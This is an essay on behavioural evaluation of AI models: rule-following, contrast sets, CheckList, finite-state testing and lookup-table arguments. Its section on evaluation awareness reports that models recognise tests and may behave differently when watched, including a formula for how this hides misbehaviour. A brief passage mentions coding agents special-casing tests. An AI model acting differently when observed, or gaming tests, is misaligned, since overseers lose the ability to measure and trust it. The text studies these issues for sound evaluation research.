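In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, a later paper that Lupyan co-wrote, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) say that "a large minority" of people can define "even" but misclassify numbers like 798. They attribute these errors to how the brain represents numbers rather than to inattention. Applying the rule requires ignoring everything about a number except whether two divides it, but the brain's representation also includes irrelevant details such as the number's size and the colour of the print. In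 this representation, 798 lies closer than 400 to the boundary between even and odd, and it sometimes ends up on the wrong side.

Bier and colleagues describe the errors as both systematic and occasional. Someone whose judgement is correct but noisy would get 798 wrong now and then, whereas someone who calls it odd every time must be using something besides the last digit, perhaps the 7 and the 9. Asking the same person about the same number on several occasions would help to tell these cases apart.

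Lupyan concludes that people only approximate rules and never completely ignore the irrelevant details of an input. This could mean that people have the rule for even numbers but apply it badly, or that nobody has it in the strict sense that a program that checks the last digit does. Either way, if one wrong answer proves that a model lacks a rule, then many adults who can define the rule lack it too.

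Models also sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it. Barman and colleagues gave ten models 214 school mathematics problems and asked for a general formula for each. The models then had to apply each formula to a matching problem with a new setting and new quantities. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It had to apply the same formulas in both versions of the test, but it solved 181 of the 191 matching problems in the basic version and only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the quantities.

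### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists usually describe this gap as one between competence and performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly.

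In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge", which is part of the usual definition of competence but which some people would reserve for humans.

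The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign the highest probability to the right continuation.

If evaluators apply the distinction between competence and performance too freely, no evidence can count against a claim of competence. If "ideal conditions" means whatever conditions lead to correct answers, then a system that is right even once is competent, and every failure can be blamed on the conditions. A defender of quus could even say that Jones is a competent quadder who suffers a lapse whenever a number is 57 or more. Kripke found this problem in appeals to what Jones would do under ideal conditions.

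To keep the claim testable, an evaluator has to identify the interfering factor without relying on the errors it is supposed to explain away. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for one such factor, an irrelevant task demand. It must make performance worse, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. It also seems necessary that removing the factor does not supply the missing ability. For example, an evaluator could give a nervous student a quiet room but not a worked solution. If the student keeps making the errors in the quiet room, nervousness was not the explanation.

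### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf use the distinction to warn against two biases. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability the test is meant to measure. They repeat both warnings in the journal version of their paper (Rathkopf and Millière, 2026).

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also directly compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar takes an additional ability, which a model can lack even if it tracks grammatical agreement.

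Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between language models and people. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The examples may have taught the models something as well as explaining the task, but so may the people's practice.

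It is sometimes unclear which demands are irrelevant. Language models can solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Counting is arguably part of finding the analogy in this version, so the two sides disagree about what the ability includes as well as what the models can do.

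The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf would count a network as competent if it learned a general method for addition, even if the method differed from the human one. They would not count a lookup table of memorised sums, because it doesn't work for new cases. They consider the objection that human thinking is the only undisputed example available, and reply that it is a good place to start looking but shouldn't be part of the definition of competence. If the definition required brain tissue, no computer could be competent.

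People also tend to exaggerate how well humans do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this anthropofabulation, a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, and questions why researchers should excuse human mistakes as performance errors while counting every mistake a model makes. Some people call 798 odd, which is a good reason to measure human accuracy before using it as a standard.

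### What a slip in a carry shows

Bie and colleagues found that models adding long numbers sometimes carry a 1 when a column adds up to 9. Suppose a model answers 39 to 10 + 19. It may add column by column and have made one mistake. It may be following a different rule exactly, such as "carry whenever a column reaches 9". Or it may have no rule for addition and have produced a number that looked about right.

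It takes a large set of answers to distinguish the three explanations, because a single answer fits all of them. A model that always carried at 9 would get every column that sums to 9 wrong, just as Smith gets every carry wrong. Bie and colleagues found occasional errors that looked roughly independent of one another. A model that was only guessing plausible numbers would also make many errors in columns far from the threshold. The errors on close carries therefore look more like slips in a procedure than like a different rule or no rule.

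The model may still not be using the procedure that schoolchildren learn. Someone who compares each column's total with 10 exactly should find a total of 9 no harder than a total of 3. A model that errs mostly near 10 may be estimating whether the total is large enough to carry, much as people seem to place 798 near a boundary between even and odd. Whether to call this addition with a blurred threshold or something other than addition is partly a matter of terminology.

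The errors could also come from an irrelevant demand of the test, since the models had to answer without written working. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors disappeared when it could run code, but Python was then doing the addition. This shows that the model can state the rule as a program, as Lupyan's participants could state the definition of "even", but not that the network can carry out the rule itself.

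Barman and colleagues tested models on addition with written working, without handing the sum to another program. The prompt told the models to add the last digits, pass on the carry and repeat, writing down every step. Each model was given 100 problems of each length. The table's prediction for 35-digit problems assumes a constant error rate per digit, so it is the five-digit accuracy raised to the seventh power.

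| Model | Correct at 5 digits | Predicted at 35 digits | Correct at 35 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 82% | 25% | 0% |

Steady slips could explain Qwen's decline, since its 39% is compatible with the prediction given only 100 problems per length. But they can't explain Llama's decline, even allowing for the uncertainty in the 82%. If Llama's true accuracy were 25%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion.

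Qwen got 90 five-digit sums right but correctly recorded the steps for only 24 of them. Barman and colleagues conclude that correct sums do not show that a model applied the rule. Qwen failed to follow the written instructions in the other 66, but it may have found those sums by another method, so they don't show that it lacks a rule for addition. Assuming that any such method is inferior would be mechanistic chauvinism. Qwen's accuracy on longer and unfamiliar sums is better evidence of whether its method is general.

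### Reporting range and reliability

An evaluator can avoid the question of whether a system "has" a rule, and report over what range and how reliably its answers conform to the rule. In the notation for classifiers, a system s conforms to the rule r on a range of inputs R with error rate at most ε if

P_D( s(x) = r(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε

where the distribution D covers only inputs in R. The report also has to state the prompt and whether the system could use tools or written working. A zero-error horizon is the special case in which ε is 0 and R contains every input up to a certain size.

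Bier and colleagues proposed a similar approach to comparing people and machines. Players learn by trial and error which coloured blocks they may move, and into which bucket. The researchers planned to measure how well and how quickly each player learns, without trying to extract the rule from the machine. A rule inside a neural network is hard to put into readable form, and people may state one rule while playing by another.

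Kripke's own solution is similar. He stops looking for a fact inside Jones and asks instead when other people are entitled to say that Jones means addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are entitled to say so if they observe in enough cases that Jones's answers agree with theirs.

This approach gives no reason to expect correct answers outside the range. People who say that a calculator "can add" usually mean that they would trust it with a sum nobody has tried. A record of correct sums up to 20 digits doesn't justify that trust at 21 digits without some further assumption about how the system works. Conformity is also little help in working out how to fix an error. Smith needs to learn how to carry, whereas someone who knows how but occasionally slips needs to check their work. On a short enough list of sums, both could get the same score.

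Some philosophers think that behavioural testing leaves out rule-following. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify a participant's actions. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people keep correcting, with a model under test, whose outputs are compared with a fixed set of past judgements.

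But people also correct models in conversation. An evaluator could tell a model why its label for 798 is wrong and then check its labels for other numbers with an odd tens digit and an even last digit. If those labels were all correct, that would be evidence that the model can use a correction. But it would still be evidence about outputs, so someone who thinks following a rule takes more than giving right answers would not have to accept it as proof.

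## Counterexamples and better behavioural tests

Researchers found almost every failure described so far by looking only at outputs. HANS exposed the word-overlap shortcut, and working through short bit strings exposed GPT-5.2's error on 11000. A defender of behavioural evaluation can therefore blame the test sets rather than the method. An i.i.d. test has the same gaps as the training data, so it can't show what a model does in those gaps, but an evaluator can write inputs that fill them.

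### Tests that change one thing at a time

One way to write such inputs comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's functions one by one without reading its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this practice to language models and called the result CheckList. The evaluator draws up a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test. The tens-digit classifier, which scored 98% on data where the last two digits usually match, does badly on all three:

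- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple items with known answers that target one behaviour. An evaluator could combine an odd tens digit with an even last digit, which gives 25 two-digit numbers from 10 to 98. The tens-digit classifier gets every one wrong.
- **Invariance tests** change something that should not affect the answer. Swapping the tens digit for a different one never changes a number's parity, but it changes this classifier's answer five times out of nine.
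- **Directional expectation tests** change the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding 1 should always flip the label. The tens-digit classifier flips its label only when the last digit is 9, so it fails 90% of the time.

The second and third types often need no answer key, because the evaluator only has to compare two outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. When they added an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, Google's commercial program rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive. The programs from Google, Microsoft and Amazon all failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

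BERT and its successor RoBERTa had almost equal benchmark scores, 91.1% and 91.3%, on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. But in a CheckList test where one question asked about someone's life before becoming an agent and the other about the same person's life afterwards, BERT always got the answer wrong and RoBERTa always got it right. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

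A failed test still needs interpretation. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but it had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative". The researchers counted its answer as neutral when it gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. The failures may show only that BERT had no proper way to answer "neutral".

### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

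A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small way that should change the answer. Linguists use the term for words such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in a single sound. For parity, 38 and 39 are a minimal pair. A rule that ignores the last digit gives both the same label and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on a test made of such pairs, whatever other features of the number it uses.

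Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea from pairs to sets. An expert takes an item x from an existing test set and makes small edits, most of which change the correct answer. The edited items form a contrast set, which is a sample of inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures how far apart two inputs are. No good formula for d exists for language, so the experts judge closeness themselves.

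The main measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. If 24 is the original and 25 is the edit, the tens-digit classifier gets 24 right and 25 wrong. Its consistency on such pairs is 0%, while random guessing would average 25%.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets by editing test items, with most edits taking one to three minutes, and tested a strong model of the time on each. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, and it got 39.0% of the sets completely right. For four of the data sets, the researchers also tested themselves on items that colleagues had edited. Their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so greater difficulty can't explain most of the models' losses.

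BERT scored 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. If it had never got both reviews in a pair wrong, its consistency would have been 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, and the actual figure was 77.8%. So in nearly all the failed pairs, BERT must have got exactly one review right. Since the edits reversed the correct label, it missed the change and gave both reviews the same label.

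Exhaustive testing of small instances, the method behind the zero-error horizon, doesn't require anyone to decide what to vary. If the test counts up from 10, the tens-digit classifier fails on the first number. The classifier that mislabels only numbers ending in 38 fails on 38, an exception that a random test can miss. But exhaustive testing of small instances doesn't cover larger inputs, so it can't detect a rule like "queven" that changes at a million.

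### What wrong answers have in common

When a model makes enough mistakes, the pattern in them can hint at how it works. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open-weight models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion weights, got 56.4% of them right. It wrote the wrong tens digit 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one.

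Random errors would preserve parity much less often, 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. Adjusting for the model's preference for certain digits hardly changes this baseline.

This counts against the obvious explanation that the carries were off by one. A carry that is off by one makes the digit off by one, which changes its parity. Such errors can account for at most 7.3% of the wrong tens digits. Off-by-one carries seem to be the main problem further to the left, since 64% of the errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one.

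Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than which digit it is, but they have not yet looked inside the model to check. The effect also varies between models. In two other Qwen models, 69.5% and 67.9% of wrong tens digits had the correct parity, while in models from Meta and Google the rate was about chance. Higher accuracy did not mean a stronger effect, since Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B but showed a much weaker pattern.

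Error analysis depends on a model making mistakes, so it works best on weak models and cannot be applied when a model gets every item right.

### Equal scores, different strategies

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the general case for better tests of behaviour in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. They focus mainly on agents, which use websites and other software to carry out tasks over many steps. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Anyone who records only the discount will rate them equally.

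Write M(π) for the score of an agent π, and φ(π) for a property the evaluator cares about, such as its strategy. If two agents have the same M but different φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test B, in their sense, is an analysis of the agents' actions that does:

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

A coding agent might make all the tests pass by writing special cases for them, or by repairing the underlying fault. The size and structure of its edits can show which it did. A shopping agent might find what the customer wants, or recommend whatever has the best ratings. An evaluator can change the ratings and see whether the recommendations change too.

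Cherep and colleagues also cite research on simulated walking robots that found a simple oscillator that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. With noisy sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. This simple change to the environment revealed an important difference that the benchmark scores had not shown.

They consider benchmarks effective whenever the score identifies the property of interest, and don't want to abolish them. They also see research on models' internals as complementary, but argue that its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings.

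This is a good argument for properties that show up in an agent's behaviour, as many important ones do. But the definition of B assumes that a suitable test exists. If φ is the procedure a program uses, two programs can differ in φ and still give the same output for every input, as the last-digit reader and the program that keeps subtracting two do. No B based on outputs can separate them.

### Guessing the shortcut

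All of these methods except exhaustive testing depend on someone choosing what to vary. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a parity classifier has trouble with long numbers, minus signs and commas. The evaluator fills a CheckList grid with thousands of tests built from the original data, so the last two digits still match in 98% of them. The tens-digit classifier scores about 98% in every row.

A uniform sample of whole numbers exposes the tens-digit classifier even if nobody suspects the tens digit. Language has no comparable sample, because strings of random words are mostly gibberish and any more sensible way of choosing sentences reintroduces somebody's habits. Gardner and colleagues admit that even experts won't think of every gap. They describe contrast sets as having "only negative predictive power", since a failure shows that a model departs from the intended rule but a success can't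 confirm that the model follows it.

A classifier can also pass a set of counterexamples by using a new shortcut. The tens-digit classifier scores 0% on numbers such as 38 and 798, but a classifier that always answers "even" scores 100%, as does one that reads the tens digit and gives the opposite answer. Adding 39 and 799 to the test lowers both scores to 50%.

### The car-wash question

The same problem has turned up in tests of recent language models. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most models recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time.

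A model might say "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. To tell these apart, an evaluator can ask about someone going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. In the first case the model would now say "walk", and in the second it would still say "drive".

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs. In one version of each everyday decision, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint. For example, the object to be moved is a lamp instead of a couch. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best option in each version.

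Let p₁ be how often a model chooses the option that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and p₀ how often it chooses that option when the constraint is gone. Two scores follow:

selectivity = p₁ − p₀

paired accuracy = ½(p₁ + 1 − p₀)

A model that always chooses the constraint-heavy option has p₁ = p₀ = 1. It gets 100% on a test made only of constrained items, but its selectivity is 0 and its paired accuracy is 50%. In general, the one-sided test overstates paired accuracy by

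p₁ − ½(p₁ + 1 − p₀) = ½( p₀ − (1 − p₁) )

This is half the difference between how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there and how often it misses one that is. The difference was positive for all ten models that Li and colleagues tested. The table shows five of them.

| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Acts as if it applied when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
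| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on constrained items but fourth in selectivity. It chose the constraint-heavy option in both versions of 19 pairs, and never chose the tempting option in both versions of a pair. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the items. The models are older than today's best, so their scores matter less than the change in the models' ranking.

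One-sided tests also mislead people who are trying to fix the problem. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, its accuracy on constrained items barely changed, but it applied absent constraints 4.9 percentage points more often. A test without the second version of each item, where the constraint is absent, would have missed this harm. Grading can go wrong in the same way, as when a grader model given the constraint from the first version marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong.

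In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking. If a model fully accounted for the need to bring the car, distance would make no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking was lower than for a trip to a coffee shop, but it fell with distance along much the same curve. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving at every distance, mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Tested only on the original question, it would have seemed to be the only model that accounted for the need to bring the car.

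These results support behavioural evaluation, since better behavioural tests exposed what the simpler ones had missed. But a model could also use a shortcut to pass a pair, such as the rule "drive if the text mentions something heavy" for the couch-and-lamp pair. An evaluator would need another item to catch that, perhaps about someone who only wants to look at a couch.

### Why a flat response is ambiguous

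*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) shows how many changes are enough for a simple class of systems that take several positive numbers and output another. One example is measuring the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the picture. The speed is proportional to each of three inputs: the distance in pixels (v₁), the scale in millimetres per pixel (v₂) and the frame rate (v₃).

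Suppose that the system's report has the form

report = κ · v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · v₃^θ₃

with κ a constant. The exponent θ₂ states how much the report depends on the scale, and it is 0 if the system ignores the scale. A correct system has all three exponents equal to 1. If an evaluator multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, the report changes by a factor r, where

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

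Each experiment therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns. Solving for all three takes three independent equations, and for n inputs it takes n. Making the same change larger doesn't help, because it only multiplies both sides of an equation the evaluator already has.

The table gives the factor by which four systems' reports change in three experiments. Resizing the picture doubles the distance in pixels but halves the millimetres per pixel, so the true speed stays the same.

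| System | Ruler's markings claim twice the length | Picture at twice the size | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures correctly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports the same speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A flat response, meaning a factor of 1, can have several explanations. In the first column, it could come from a system that tracks the droplet carefully but ignores the ruler, or from one that ignores the whole video. In the second column, a flat response is correct, but the system that ignores the whole video also gives it. The first and third columns are enough to tell these four systems apart, but a system that ignores the distance in pixels would match the correct one in both. Only the second column distinguishes those two, because the faulty system's report would halve when the picture doubles in size.

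Invariance tests for parity have the same weakness. If an evaluator changes the hundreds digit of 798 and the label stays the same, the classifier may be using the last digit, using the tens digit or labelling every number "even". The evaluator also has to make changes that should flip the label.

Khanbayov and colleagues also calculate what a system could score without using the ruler. They showed each video with three versions of the ruler, equally often, and asked for the scale, so a system that always gives the same answer can be right a third of the time. Three vision–language models, which accept images and video as well as text, did far worse, with one correct answer between them in 726 attempts. They mostly reported round values such as 1 millimetre per mark, when the true spacing on the unaltered ruler was 1.5875 millimetres. When told to ignore the video and report that true spacing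 every time, each model scored exactly a third.

The theorem covers only systems whose reports fit the formula with fixed exponents, and real models may not. For one of the three models, halving the scale implied an exponent of +0.33 and doubling it implied −0.31, so no single exponent fit both results. For systems outside the formula, even n changes may not be enough. It is still more useful to test a second, different change than a bigger version of the first.

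### Moore's theorem

In 1956, Edward Moore proved a more general limit for machines with a finite number of internal states. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time, each symbol either changes its state or leaves it unchanged, and its output depends only on its current state. For example, a machine that computes the parity of a bit string needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It switches state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

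Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in another. If the longest string in the experiment has L symbols, the second machine can copy the first for L symbols and then reverse its answers. The "queven" example illustrates the same problem, and Moore's proof shows that no finite experiment avoids it.

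The new machine needs extra states to count up to L, so a finite experiment can be enough if the evaluator knows a limit on the number of states. Take two machines with n states each, pool their 2n states, and group them by output. Then split any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, and repeat until nothing changes. There are at least two groups at the start (unless every state has the same output) and at most 2n at the end, so this takes at most 2n − 2 rounds. If the machines' starting states end up in different groups, the round in which they separate gives the length of a string on which the outputs differ. Two machines that agree on every string of up to 2n − 2 symbols therefore agree on all strings.

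For n = 2, the limit is two symbols. An evaluator who knows that a system has at most two states can use seven strings to check that it computes the parity of bit strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. (Four of them, 0, 1, 10 and 11, are enough, because they show where each symbol leads from each state.) Correct answers to all seven prove that the system will be right on bit strings of any length.

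If the system may have up to b states, the combined total is b + 2 and the evaluator needs strings of up to b bits. That makes 2^(b+1) − 1 strings:

| Most states the system could have | Strings to test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 2,047 |
| 20 | about 2 million |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Careful selection can reduce these numbers, but someone still has to know b. For a language model, the obvious limit is too large to be useful. The model's answer can depend on the entire text so far, so each text could put it in a different state. With bit strings of up to 20 bits, that allows about two million states, and the formula would require test strings of up to two million bits. Testing all two million possible inputs would be far less work.

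The formula would become useful if someone showed that a model uses only a few states for a task. GPT-5.2's record on bit-string parity rules out the simplest version of this. It was right on every string of one to four bits but wrong on 11000, and no machine with two or three states could produce that record. Even if a model makes no errors, its outputs can't establish a limit on the number of states, because by Moore's theorem a larger machine could always have produced the same record. The limit would have to come from knowledge of how the model works.

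### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods also assume that a model responds to test inputs as it would to the same inputs in use. That may be false if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors, so models released since the study may do better still.

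Open models with 32 billion weights or fewer are worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 such models beat chance, but the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of the models were mostly recognising the prompt's format. When the researchers separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models dropped to about chance.

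Models are less likely to mention unprompted that they are being tested than to identify a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 reasoning models treated the interaction as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. These rates are lower limits on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing so.

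Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different labels. The models complied with 18.0% of the unlabelled requests on average. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The improvement was therefore not limited to requests labelled as tests. The researchers also compared several measures of recognition and its effects, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant.

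Other studies reach different conclusions. According to the research review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, strengthening or weakening models' internal recognition that they were being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between experiments. Another group of researchers added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of open models, and found that this had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

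Tests could understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises some of them. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate u when it thinks a situation is real, never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the measured rate will be (1 − q)u. With q at 45.5%, the figure for Opus 4.6 when asked, the tests would show 54.5% of the true rate. With q at 2.3%, its rate of unprompted mentions, they would show 97.7%. If q were close to 100%, the measured rate would be close to zero, and adding more test items would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

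Better tests could be easier for models to detect, because templates and minimal pairs look less like ordinary requests than the questions they replace. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

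## Same answers, different computations

Better behavioural tests distinguish two systems by finding inputs on which they give different answers. This cannot work if the systems agree on every input. For example, one program might check whether a number is even by reading its last digit, and another by repeatedly subtracting two. Both give the same answer for every number, so comparing their answers cannot show that they compute them differently.

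### Weak and strong equivalence

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asked how closely a computer program must match a person before it counts as a model of the person's thinking. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two standards he distinguished. Two systems A and B are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, so that f_A(x) = f_B(x) for every input x. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and have the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. The architecture matters because an algorithm is a series of steps, and what counts as one step depends on the machine. A machine with a built-in multiplier finds 12 × 25 in one step, while a machine that can only add has to add twelve 25s.

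The neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: the function a system computes (computational), the steps and representations it uses (algorithmic), and the physical device that carries out the steps (implementation). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they agree at the computational level and strongly equivalent if they agree at the algorithmic level. Richardson and colleagues think a brain and a transformer will probably never be strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, and don't need to be.

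Even weak equivalence is a stronger claim than most test results can support. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues call it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition, but they also cite tests in which a small change of wording changed how people understood a task but not how the model treated it. If people's answers change and Centaur's don't, the two compute different functions. Centaur agrees with people on a large sample of inputs, which falls short of weak equivalence.

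### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically whatever anyone might say to them, even though only one was intelligent. He was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This view refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

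His counterexample is a machine that looks up every reply in a table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, sets out how it works:

1. The test has a time limit, such as an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. For every message the judge could open with, the programmers store one sensible reply.
3. For every message the judge could send next, they store a reply that fits the conversation so far, and they continue in this way until the hour is up.
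4. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and sends the stored reply.

McDermott adds that the table must also store the timing of each keystroke, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

Block objects to the machine because it only searches a list, not because its mechanism is unfamiliar. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose psychology works differently, and says that denying them intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

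The table would be too large to build. If the judge's opening message is 500 characters long and each character is one of 100, there are 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible messages, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. McDermott reports an argument by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot that the table therefore matters only if Turing was trying to define thinking. If he was claiming only that any machine that passes in the actual world thinks, a machine that cannot exist there is no counterexample. Block replies, in a passage quoted by course notes on Podchaser, that the machine does not have to be feasible, only logically possible, because behaviourists were analysing the concept of intelligence.

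Block's reply works against a definition because a definition has to hold in every possible case, but an evaluator is testing a real model, which has limited storage. A model whose weights fit in a data centre cannot contain 10¹⁰⁰⁰ stored replies, so if it replies sensibly to messages that nobody chose in advance, it must be doing more than looking up replies. This inference relies on the model's outputs and on an internal fact, its size, much as a finite test of a parity machine is conclusive when the number of states has a known limit. It rules out a complete lookup table, but not a model that has memorised a lot and computes the rest.

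Other critics accept that the table is possible but deny that it supports Block's conclusion. McDermott points out that nobody would have to write the replies. If someone had a working program of a human mind, automatic transformations could turn it into a table, just as programmers optimise software by computing results in advance. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the original program with thoughts should be willing to credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example does not show that internal processes matter.

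### Two parity networks with the same output

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two much smaller networks that show the problem exactly. Each network has four units, which are either on or off and all update at the same time.

In the recurrent network, each unit takes the other three as input and computes their parity, switching on if an odd number of them are on. The four units are correct with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a feed-forward chain, where signals travel in only one direction. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

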